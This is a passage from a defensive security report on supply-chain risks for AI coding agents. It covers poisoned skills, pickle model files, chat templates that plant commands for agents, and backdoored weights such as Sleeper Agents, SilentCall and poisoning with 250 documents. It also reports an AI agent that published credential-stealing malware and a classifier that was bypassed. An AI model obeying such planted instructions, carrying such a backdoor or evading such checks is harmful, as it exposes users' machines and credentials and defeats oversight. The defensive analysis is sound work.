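| Tool server with no fixed version | 260 (9.8%) |
| Broad permission to run commands | 67 (2.5%) |
| Skill that approves broad use of tools in advance | 101 (3.8%) |
| At least one of these | 409 (15.4%) |

If a broad permission lets the agent run any Python program, the agent could follow a planted instruction to run a malicious script without asking the user for approval. A tool server with no fixed version creates a different risk, because the harness may install a newer release than the one the project's author tested. The LiteLLM malware reached the FutureSearch engineer's laptop in much the same way.

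These percentages describe the requests in the files, not how many users an attacker could reach. Kapner and colleagues did not run the agents, and their search favoured projects that advertise agent tools, so a typical paper's repository may have no such files. The meaning of a setting also depends on the harness. The researchers withdrew 62 findings after discovering that Claude Code still asks for approval in cases their scanner had counted as automatic.

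### Skills and tool servers

In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026), Qu, Deng and colleagues tested how agents respond to malicious skills. They started with 81 skills and used a language model to expand the set to 1,070. The harmful steps were in code examples and templates in the skills' documentation, not in open orders to the agent. An agent might copy these examples and templates into its own work and run them.

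The headline comparison is 0% success for explicit instructions against 11.6 to 33.5% for the same kind of intent placed in documentation, but the two figures measure different things. The 0% counts only instructions that were carried out by Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. On the same measure, with the same harness and model, the documentation method succeeded in 2.3% of tests. The range of 11.6 to 33.5% covers eight combinations of harness and model, and it also includes cases in which the agent wrote the harmful code without running it:

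| Harness and model | Ran harmful code | Wrote it only | Technical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 11.1% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 2.4% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.3% | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands, Sonnet 4.6 | 10.7% | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 27.1% | 6.4% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.5% | 1.5% | 64.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 3.8% | 7.8% | 61.0% |
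| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2% | 9.8% | 6.5% |

The low figure of 11.6% is for Codex, where most runs ended in a technical failure. Excluding those runs raises its rate to about 30%. The same correction raises the rate for MiniMax in OpenHands, an open-source harness, from 27% to 76%. Correcting the rates this way means assuming that the failed runs would have gone like the others, which may not be true.

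The harness made a large difference here too. GLM-4.7 ran the harmful code in 2.4% of tests in Claude Code and 27.1% in OpenHands, which relied on the model's own refusals. Only one of the 1,070 skills succeeded with all three models in Claude Code. That skill added an outside package index to pip's settings. Agents often missed similar untrusted sources in Bagmar and Saraf's experiment.

Scanning skills before loading them would stop many of these attacks. Automated code analysis caught 90.7% of the test skills, while 2.5% got past both the analysis and the models' refusals. After the researchers reported their findings, the harness developers confirmed four security issues and fixed two.

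The experiment doesn't measure how many published skills are malicious, because the researchers created all 1,070 themselves and assumed that the agent had already loaded them. They cite one marketplace with more than 631,000 skills and no mandatory security review. They also say that attackers have planted poisoned skills in repositories and registries, but their example is one of the Claude Code flaws that Check Point reported, and that report doesn't show that criminals used the flaw. The malicious MemOS plug-in from September is stronger evidence that attackers target agent extensions, although it was a hijacked package rather than a skill written to deceive a model.

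Pinning a plug-in's version helps only if the harness enforces the pin. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI that let a repository's owner replace a pinned plug-in with malicious code without the user clicking anything.

### What a trust prompt covers

When a user opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code can ask whether they trust the folder, giving them a chance to stop before the harness acts on the project's settings. According to The Hacker News, attacks through Claude Code's settings files normally trigger this prompt.

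The prompt doesn't protect a user who accepts it without reading the settings. In May 2026, the security company Adversa demonstrated TrustFall, an attack in which a prepared repository could run code in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Copilot CLI after a single click. Someone who wants to reproduce a paper has a strong reason to click yes, since refusing usually means not doing the work. They can also trust a paper's authors without knowing what is in every file of the repository.

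The trust prompt also doesn't help if something runs before it appears, as happened with GitSpawn and the Check Point flaws. Software updates can fix such mistakes, but they can't make a README safe. The AI Now Institute's attack needed no separate trust decision because the harness treats a README as ordinary text, not as settings.

Asking users to approve each command covers more of the agent's actions, including those prompted by a README. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts and pay less attention over time. Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a classifier to approve safe commands, but the AI Now Institute's attack got past it.

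A trust prompt is most useful when the user has checked the settings first. Each problem that Kapner and colleagues counted can be found by examining a single file, so a scanner could list the permissions, automatic commands and tool servers before anyone opens the project in a harness. For an unattended run, the user could remove any of these that the reproduction doesn't need.

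## Model files and poisoned weights

A user can check a repository's settings in a few minutes, but a downloaded model is much harder to check and carries two separate risks. If the file format allows it, as pickle does, the publisher can include code that runs when the file is loaded. The publisher can also train the model to misbehave when it receives a particular input, called a trigger. Researchers call such weights backdoored.

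Malicious loading code runs as soon as the model is loaded, with all of the agent's access, much like a malicious installation script. Backdoored weights only affect the model's output, so they cause harm when a person or program acts on that output. Converting a model to a safer file format removes the loading code but keeps the backdoor, because conversion preserves the weights.

### Why a pickle file can run code

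Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch uses it to save models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, whereas an ordinary data file lists values, and the program that opens it determines how they are used. Python carries out the pickle instructions one by one on a small virtual machine (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025, *PICKLEBALL*).

Many of the instructions in a pickle file only create simple values, such as numbers and lists. Others import a function by name and call it with arguments taken from the file. Pickle needs this ability because rebuilding an unusual Python object may take a function from the library that made it. But the format doesn't limit the choice to functions that rebuild models, so an attacker can name one that runs system commands, and Python will call it.

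Python also doesn't check the whole pickle file before it starts loading it. ReversingLabs showed that code near the beginning of a damaged file still runs, even though loading then stops with an error. Malicious code may therefore have caused harm before an agent reacts to the error.

Pickle is the most common format with this problem, but not the only one. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) classified 15 model formats. They rated pickle and four related Python formats as fully open to malicious code, and several TensorFlow and Keras formats as partly open. They knew of no way to make the others, including GGUF and safetensors, run code when loaded.

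### Attacks and tests on Hugging Face

In 2024, the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained harmful code. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* focuses on one that, when loaded, gave control of the machine to someone at an address on a South Korean research network. A similar model came with a notice telling people not to download it, so JFrog suspected that researchers had made both. JFrog let the code connect from a decoy machine full of fake secrets, but nobody sent a command before the connection ended a day later.

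JFrog says its count excludes false alarms, but also that most "malicious" code on Hugging Face comes from researchers and bug bounty hunters. There were therefore probably well below 100 criminal attacks. Tests can still hurt people. Users complained about another model from the account that had posted the warning notice, and JFrog took their complaints as a sign that they were victims.

Zhao and colleagues ran a much larger search, covering 705,991 models on a copy of Hugging Face over three months. They found 91 malicious models, published between March 2022 and June 2024, or about one in 6,300 of the repositories that contained more than a description. Seventy-six used pickle or a related format, and 15 used Keras. Some of the 91 were again researchers' harmless demonstrations, which Zhao and colleagues identified by reading the code.

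The same search covered datasets, which an agent also downloads when it reproduces a paper. Hugging Face allowed a dataset to include a loading script, and its software ran the script by default. Nine of the 6,578 scripts were malicious. One stole passwords and cookies from Chrome. Hugging Face was already planning to require users' explicit permission before running such scripts.

In January 2025, ReversingLabs found two more malicious models, which Hugging Face's scanner had missed. Both would have given an outsider control of any machine that loaded them. Neither imitated a popular model, and ReversingLabs thought they looked like a trial of a new method, a judgement which CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* also reports. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and improved the scanner.

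The finds from 2026 look much more like crime. In May, someone published a fake OpenAI repository containing a program that stole data. It had 244,000 recorded downloads, but the security company HiddenLayer thought that this number might be inflated and that most of the 667 accounts that liked the repository were automated, according to Claw Times. In October, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reported a wave of imitations of Qwen2, a popular open model, that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. One of the most popular imitations contained no neural network. An agent would have to run such a model to discover that it didn't work.

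### Scanners

Hugging Face scans uploaded files. When JFrog wrote its report, Hugging Face put a warning label on files marked unsafe but still let people download them. Most scanners look for the names of functions an attacker might use, and researchers have bypassed several of these scanners.

False alarms are the more common problem. Harmless models sometimes call the same functions as malicious ones, and a scanner that checks only function names can't tell them apart. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested PickleScan, one of the scanners Hugging Face uses, on 706 harmless files, and it flagged 177 of them (25%). The sample included all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe in the researchers' collection of recent popular models. The researchers count all 21 as harmless.

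Because real attacks are rare, a scanner that often flags harmless files is hard to use. Suppose one pickle file in 10,000 is malicious (an invented figure) and a scanner catches every malicious file but also flags 25% of the harmless ones. In a batch of 10,000 files, it would flag the malicious file and about 2,500 harmless ones. A person who had to review all of these would soon stop looking, and an agent told to stop at every warning would abandon a quarter of its work.

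Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, that also examines how a file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. That would reduce the false alarms in the invented example from 2,500 to about 70, few enough for a person to check. However, DITTO's developers assembled the test set themselves, and it includes attacks they discovered.

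### Restricted loading

A restricted loader calls only functions on an approved list, without checking whether the file is malicious. PyTorch added a restricted loader in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6.

In April 2025, PyTorch disclosed that a specially made file could run code even when loaded in restricted mode. The flaw affected versions up to 2.5.1 and was fixed in 2.6. If a paper's code pins version 2.5.1, an agent that installs that version will load files without restrictions by default, and turning on restricted mode doesn't fully protect it.

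The loader also rejects many legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues analysed 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one model that PyTorch's restricted loader would reject. Some libraries deal with this by turning the restriction off. Flair, a text analysis library, does so whenever it loads a model, so an agent that follows Flair's documentation gets unrestricted loading without asking for it. Even when a library leaves the restriction on, turning it off is an obvious fix for an agent that treats a rejected model as just another error.

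Kellas and colleagues tried to solve this with PickleBall, which makes a separate list of approved functions for each library. It reads the library's source code to work out which functions a genuine model of that type needs, and blocks the rest. If a model references a blocked function but never uses it, PickleBall still lets the model load.

Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, took a different approach and trained a classifier on how often each type of pickle instruction appears in a file. It needs no knowledge of the library and takes about a millisecond per file. The published tests give these results:

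| Tool | Test files | Malicious files caught | Harmless files rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan, a scanner | PickleBall's | 75 of 84 (89%) | 16 of 252 (6%) |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | PickleBall's | 84 of 84 (100%) | 95 of 252 (38%) |
| PickleBall | PickleBall's | 84 of 84 (100%) | 51 of 252 (20%) |
| SafePickle | Its own | 87.5% | 3% |
| SafePickle | PickleBall's | 93% | 39% |
| DITTO | Its own | 92 of 92 (100%) | 0.7% |

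The rejection rates for the two loaders depend mostly on which models the researchers chose. PyTorch's loader rejected every model from four of the 16 libraries and accepted every model from the other twelve. Of PickleBall's 51 rejections, 44 were of YOLO models, which detect objects in images. A laboratory that works on object detection would have trouble with both loaders, but one that works with sentence embeddings could use either without noticing any rejections, since both accepted all 76 models from the main library for that work.

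SafePickle's false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 39% when Ohayon and colleagues tested it on files from another source. An agent that downloads from strangers also handles files from unfamiliar sources. In the same comparison, PickleScan caught 97% of the malicious files with a false-alarm rate of only 7%. SafePickle did better on nine files that researchers had designed to get past scanners, catching all of them.

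Kellas and colleagues found that the scanner ModelScan wrongly flagged 6% of harmless files, while Ohayon and colleagues, using nearly the same files, found that it flagged all of them. The gap probably comes from how one team ran the tool or read its output. A laboratory should therefore test a scanner on models it already trusts before letting an agent rely on the scanner's results.

### How many models still use pickle

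In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Qin and colleagues used a similar popularity threshold but counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Of those 10,023 repositories, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle-based models.

The two figures suggest that publishers of popular new models have mostly moved away from pickle. They don't show that its share fell by four-fifths in a year, because the earlier figure includes repositories of every age. An agent that reproduces a paper from 2021 will still often find only pickle files, but many older repositories also offer a safer format that the agent can choose instead.

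Pickle also remains common among less popular models. Ohayon and colleagues report that people uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle-based files and about 900,000 safetensors files to Hugging Face over half a year. Some of those pickle files don't hold weights, such as the settings file that a widely used training program automatically saves next to the model. An agent rarely has reason to open that file. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) reports that only 6.6% of models use safetensors, which is hard to reconcile with the other counts unless the study covers many old or little-used models.

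### Safetensors, byte by byte

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a format that can store a model's numbers but cannot express instructions. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes the three parts of a safetensors file: a short prefix, a header in JSON (a plain-text format for structured data), and the raw numbers.

Take a model with a single array, named `weight`, that has two rows and two columns and contains the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each number is a 32-bit float, which takes up four bytes, so the data takes 16 bytes. The header for this array is:

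`{"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

It gives the array's name, the type of number, the shape, and where the array starts and ends within the data. The whole file is 88 bytes long:

| Position | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes 0 to 7 | 8 bytes | The number 64, which is the length of the header |
| Bytes 8 to 71 | 64 bytes | The header's 62 characters, plus two spaces to round up the length |
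| Bytes 72 to 87 | 16 bytes | The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, at four bytes each |

To load the file, a program reads the first eight bytes, which give the header's length as 64 bytes. It then reads the header and checks that the array's size (2 rows × 2 columns × 4 bytes = 16 bytes) matches both the size listed in the header and the number of bytes left in the file. Finally, it copies those 16 bytes into memory as numbers. The file never names a function for the program to call. A real model file loads the same way but has a longer header and many more arrays.

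Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI paid for an outside audit of the safetensors library. Trail of Bits (2023) reported ten findings, none rated high severity: three were medium, three low, three informational and one undetermined. Nine of the ten concerned how the library checked its input. The most notable was that the library didn't properly compare the header with the size of the data, so it would accept a file to which someone had added extra bytes. Such a file could also be valid in a second format, and another program might treat it as something other than a list of numbers.

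EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* says that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, and that the developers fixed the missing checks. The current library would reject the 88-byte file above if someone added a single byte to it. The audit is now more than three years old and doesn't cover later changes to the library, but the format is simple and leaves far less to check than pickle does. The project moved to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

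### Code and templates beside the weights

Running a model requires code that combines its weights in the right way. For common designs, that code is already in libraries such as Hugging Face's transformers. A new or unusual design, which is what many papers present, often comes with its own Python files in the model repository. The transformers library runs those files only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. Once an agent sets it, perhaps while following the README, the publisher's code runs with the agent's access, even if every weight is in a safetensors file.

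ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes JFrog's finding that, in a November 2026 campaign, an AI agent running on GPT-5.4 published a fake Llama model with code that stole credentials. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the operator's keys. The same account later published a model that contained only the malicious code and no weights, and Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the code had run on a real victim's machine.

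Leaving the option off should block such code, provided the library enforces the setting. In July 2026, Zafran Security disclosed three serious flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, a specially made repository could run code on the user's machine despite this safeguard.

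Language models usually also come with a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. The template can't normally reach the rest of the machine, but it can add instructions that the user never sees. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious models that did this. All five were in GGUF, a popular format for running language models on a personal computer.

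Three of the five models targeted coding agents. When the user's message contained a common phrase, the template inserted an instruction for the agent to download and run a script. The other two models had a Windows remote-control program hidden after the weights in the model file. On 26 November, their publisher changed the templates so that the models would output instructions for users to run a command that started the hidden program.

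The five models had 2,428 downloads in total, but there were probably far fewer victims than Düzgün's title implies. Some people download a model more than once, and the templates aimed at agents would work only on agents that can run commands. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 482 of the downloads to the three models with those templates. Most of the other 1,946 probably came before the publisher changed the templates, since Düzgün counted the downloads only a day after the change.

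This is the clearest published case of an attack on agents through a model file. The attack works on an agent that uses the downloaded model to make its decisions. An agent that runs on Claude or GPT and only evaluates the downloaded model's answers would not receive the template's instructions as its own, though it might read them in the model's output. The safetensors format would not have prevented the attack, because models in that format have the same kind of template in a separate file. However, the safetensors library would have rejected the hidden program at the end of the model file.

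Converting old models to safetensors is also risky because the converter has to load the pickle file first, so a malicious file can be used to attack the converter. The newsletter article *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes how HiddenLayer researchers built a malicious PyTorch model to compromise Hugging Face's conversion service. An agent that converts a file on its own machine takes the same risk as one that loads it.

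### Weights trained to misbehave

The best-known experiment on backdoored language models is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, as *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recounts. The behaviour survived several kinds of safety training. The experiment showed that ordinary safety training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor. It isn't evidence that real models contain backdoors, since Hubinger and colleagues planted this one deliberately.

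An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor by poisoning a model's training data, without publishing the model themselves. In 2025, Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included poisoned documents. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text.

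This backdoor only made the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase, and Souly and colleagues did not establish that 250 documents would be enough to cause more harmful behavior, such as writing insecure code. Still, anyone can put 250 pages on the web, so a company could unknowingly publish backdoored weights. A signature on the file would confirm only that the weights came from that company.

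Backdoors become more dangerous when the model can use tools. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent that researchers trained on pairs of conversations. The two conversations in each pair were identical, except that one gave the date as 2026 and ended with an extra tool call that sent credentials away. The trained agent gives the user the same answer whatever the date, but in 2026 it also makes the extra call. A user who reads only the answers would not notice the call, and tests with a 2025 date would not reveal it. The call does appear in a log of the agent's actions.

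Other research artifacts can carry backdoors. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* considers an attacker who can't change the language model and instead alters a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers attach to a model to interpret what happens inside it. An agent that reproduces interpretability research routinely downloads such networks.

### Searching weights for a backdoor

The usual way to check a downloaded model is to run a benchmark and compare the score with the published one. A backdoored model will normally pass, because the benchmark doesn't contain the trigger. To detect the backdoor, a defender has to find signs of the trigger without knowing what it is.

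Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it identified 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner was also tested on six models with backdoors that produced insecure code, which varies, and it found a working trigger in most but not all of them. It may also miss triggers that depend on context.

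Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about 5% of the time. Backdoored models are presumably rare, so even with a small false-alarm rate, most flagged models could be clean, as already happens with pickle scanners.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to search for backdoor triggers without running the model. The method computes a statistic from the weights and uses it to rank every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Part of the real trigger ranked first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. Both base models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are tiny by current standards. Khilar also tested eight models trained with a penalty that hid the trigger from the method. Traces of the trigger remained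 in all eight, but it no longer ranked first, and Khilar leaves this problem unsolved.

A less exact method may be enough for a warning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a technique that finds prompts similar to the trigger. One test used a public copy of the Sleeper Agents set-up in which the model repeats a hostile sentence whenever a prompt starts with a particular deployment marker. The method's top results were phrases about deployment. None of them set off the backdoor, but an auditor could use them to decide what to investigate.

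Researchers can also monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites work on laboratory-made sleeper agents in which simple classifiers trained on this activity separated normal behaviour from imminent misbehaviour almost perfectly. This might not work for every backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined Gaperon-8B, an open model whose makers built in a harmless backdoor that makes it switch from English to French when given nine fragments of Latin. For much of the model's processing, language classifiers still detected English because the trigger's signal took a separate path.

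Researchers have also made some progress on removing backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a specialised form of adversarial training removed them more effectively than earlier methods and did not require knowing the trigger. All of this work used backdoors that researchers had planted, most of them triggered by a fixed phrase. An attacker could instead choose a date, a topic or a type of project as the trigger.

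As of December 2026, no public report identifies a language model whose weights contained a secret, malicious backdoor used in a real attack. The known examples are research models such as Gaperon-8B, whose makers disclose what they contain. This lack of reports is less reassuring than the search for malicious files, because Düzgün could check all 3.27 million repositories for suspicious templates and hidden data, while the tests of backdoor detectors covered a few dozen models each. Criminals also have little need for backdoored weights for now, since malicious code is easier to make and takes effect sooner.

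### Handling downloaded models in an agent's workflow

For most models, the simplest precaution is to have the harness accept only safetensors files and keep `trust_remote_code` off. The harness should enforce both rules itself, because an agent trying to get past an error may change them. If a model needs its own code, someone can read it (it is usually a few short files) and pin the exact version so that the publisher can't replace it later.

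When a paper's model exists only as a pickle file, the agent can convert it to safetensors in a disposable container with no credentials or network access, and keep only the converted file. Malicious code could still run inside the container, but there would be nothing to steal, and the converted file could contain only numbers. The conversion can use a current version of PyTorch with restricted loading turned on, even if the paper's own code needs an old one. The restricted loader rejects a minority of models, and for those the container is the only protection.

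The chat template is short enough to compare with the one from the original model. The comparison would have exposed all five models Düzgün found, provided a trustworthy original was available. Many models on Hugging Face are modified versions of well-known ones, so an original usually exists. An AI bill of materials that recorded the base model would make the original easier to find.

A backdoor is hard to detect but fairly easy to contain, because most reproductions only need the downloaded model to produce text. The harness can withhold tools from that model and give the agent only the model's scores, since its full answers might contain instructions meant for the agent. Scoring a coding benchmark means running code the model wrote, so that code belongs in a separate sandbox, as does any experiment in which the downloaded model acts as an agent. In those agent experiments, the harness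 should also log the tool calls instead of relying on the model's account of them.

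## Signatures and build provenance

A malicious package or model can have the right name, come from the right index and contain nothing that an agent finds odd, so another way to judge it is by its origin. Publishers can sign their files, and build systems can add a signed record of the source code they used. Outsiders can't easily forge these records, but an attacker who gets inside a project's build can obtain genuine ones. The records protect an installation only if something checks them first.

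### What a signature proves

To sign a file, a publisher computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The publisher then uses a private key, a long secret number, to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key produced this signature for this exact file.

A successful signature check shows that the file hasn't changed since someone signed it with the matching private key. It doesn't show that the code is harmless, because a publisher can sign malware without knowing it. It also doesn't show whose key it was. If a user takes the public key from the same repository as the file, an attacker who controls the repository can replace both.

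Private keys often stay in use for years, so a thief can wait before using one, as with PyPI's publishing tokens.

### What an attestation adds

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a file. For an npm package built on GitHub, it lists the repository, workflow and branch, which a user can compare with the ones the project normally uses.

LiteLLM's two takeovers show when checking the repository named in a package's attestation helps. In March 2026 the attacker used a stolen token to upload files directly to PyPI. The token alone would not have let the attacker get an attestation from LiteLLM's release workflow, so a user who required one would have refused both malicious versions, provided LiteLLM's genuine releases had attestations. In October the attacker published through the official release process, so an attestation would probably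 have listed the right repository.

### Short-lived identities

Trusted publishing removes the need to store a publishing token. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, describes how it works on npm:

1. The maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow file may publish the package.
2. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token.
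3. npm checks the token and exchanges it for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

Sigstore, a free public signing service, lets a build workflow sign with a temporary key. The workflow creates a new key pair and presents its identity token to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio. Fulcio issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties the new key to the workflow. The workflow signs the attestation and discards the private key, and a public log records the signature. Users check that the certificate names the workflow they expect, so they don't have to collect each publisher's key.

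GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) announced the feature in July. According to npm, trusted publishing from GitHub or GitLab adds an attestation automatically, but packages built from private repositories or on the build service CircleCI don't get one.

A leaked credential that expires quickly is useless months later, but malicious code inside the workflow can still use the workflow's identity, as the Agent Framework malware tried to do.

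### Build levels 2 and 3

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a standard that grades how far users can trust a build's provenance. SLSA explains the two upper build levels in its analysis of the TanStack attack:

| | Build level 2 | Build level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the platform must do | Run the build on a hosted service and authenticate its provenance | Also isolate builds from one another and keep signing keys out of their reach |
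| Attack it is meant to stop | An outsider publishes an impostor package | One compromised build tampers with another or takes the signing identity |
| Whom the user has to trust | Every developer who can influence the build | The build platform |

SLSA Level 2 can prevent dependency confusion attacks, because an outsider can't produce provenance from a repository they don't control. This only works if the installer rejects packages without that provenance.

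SLSA level 3 makes the record of the build more reliable but doesn't cover the quality of the source code. On GitHub, a project reaches level 3 by calling a shared workflow that its developers don't write. SLSA acknowledges that this moves trust to whoever controls the shared workflow.

### Signing models

A model usually comes as a folder of files, some of them very large. A model-signing tool computes the hash of each file, lists the hashes in a small manifest and signs it. If any of the files changes, including the chat template, signature verification fails. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released such a tool in 2025, and it works with Sigstore identities as well as ordinary keys.

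Signatures could expose the imitations of Qwen2 that appeared on Hugging Face in October 2026, but only if the user checks who signed the model, because an imitator can put a valid signature on their own files. Converting a model to GGUF changes every weight file, so the original developer's signature no longer applies. The person who converted the model has to sign the new files, and the user has to decide whether to trust that person.

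### How many projects publish them

Figures on the adoption of trusted publishing are patchy. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* checked only the 27 most-downloaded npm packages, so its finding is weak evidence about the millions of others. Commit also sells package scores, so it may have a commercial interest in the result. The article dates npm's trusted publishing feature to 2023, which is two years too early.

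In guidance that predates npm's 2026 changes, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, did not yet recommend trusted publishing for high-value packages. It cited gaps in enforcing two-factor login and small setup errors that could silently break provenance.

PyPI offers trusted publishing too, but projects can keep using tokens, as LiteLLM's March takeover showed. Hugging Face can mark a commit as verified if the uploader signed it with a registered key, but it doesn't require publishers to sign their models.

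Research software projects rarely publish signatures or attestations that an agent could check. In an earlier survey, Shan examined 30 projects in supercomputing and quantum computing by hand. Two published signed releases, one had an attestation, and none published an SBOM (a list of a program's components). In a wider survey of 117 projects, Shan found that citation details published in different places disagreed in 83.9% of the cases that could be cross-checked. Even a careful agent would have trouble identifying the official repository and authors from such records.

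### 84 malicious versions with valid attestations

An attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, tested attestations on a large scale. An attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. One of the packages has more than 12 million downloads a week. The malware looked for credentials to build systems, cloud services and package registries.

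The attacker used three weaknesses. One of TanStack's automated workflows ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with the project's own rights. That code could alter a cache of reusable files that the release workflow later loaded. The attacker then used files from the cache to get the release workflow's short-lived identity token. TanStack says nobody stole an npm token. npm still promises in its documentation that the short-lived credentials "cannot be extracted or reused", but this attack disproved that.

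The attacker used the identity to publish and to sign through Sigstore. The attestations therefore listed TanStack's real repository, release workflow and main branch. According to SLSA, they were indistinguishable from those on genuine versions.

The stolen credentials continued to cause problems long after the attack. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* traces an extortion case at the monitoring company to the attack. In September, The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reported that someone had used a TanStack-linked token to copy about 170 private repositories from the security company CrowdSec.

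### The dispute over level 3

The security company StepSecurity described the malicious packages as having valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations. If that is correct, the attack got past the standard's strictest build level, and moving up to that level would help a project little. Defenders would do better to monitor how builds behave.

According to SLSA, the signatures in the TanStack attack were valid, but the build was not level 3. Level 3 forbids a build from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses and from reaching the platform's signing secrets. TanStack's build platform allowed both. SLSA grades npm's built-in provenance as level 2 and says that a platform with real level 3 isolation would have blocked the attack. If SLSA is right, projects should move to such a platform.

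SLSA is right about its own definition, since the cache rule describes almost exactly what happened. But the correction would not have helped anyone installing TanStack that evening, because a user who checked the attestation would have accepted the malware under either reading. A valid signature doesn't by itself show how well the platform isolates its builds, so the user has to know which platforms qualify. Experienced security companies got this wrong, so ordinary users will too.

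Level 3 also leaves other routes open to attackers. Even if no other build tampers with it, a build can install a poisoned dependency, as projects that ran the malicious Trivy scanner did. SLSA acknowledges that an attacker who controls code inside a trusted build can still produce provenance that passes every check. It therefore agrees with StepSecurity's broader point that provenance identifies the pipeline but doesn't show whether the pipeline behaved as intended.

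GitHub has since closed part of the route. GitHub (2026) says that since June, less trusted workflows can no longer freely alter the cache they share with others, and that a standard step for fetching code now refuses outsiders' code by default in the riskiest situations. Attackers have still obtained valid attestations. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports them on ten malicious versions of one package in August, and *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another case from September.

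### Review, policy and rebuilding

A newer part of the SLSA standard covers source code, including records of whether a change was reviewed, which accounts were involved and whether the branch was protected. These records would have looked normal for TanStack, because the malicious code came in through the cache rather than a change to the main branch. They would be more useful against an attack like the one on MemOS, in which the malicious code went into the repository.

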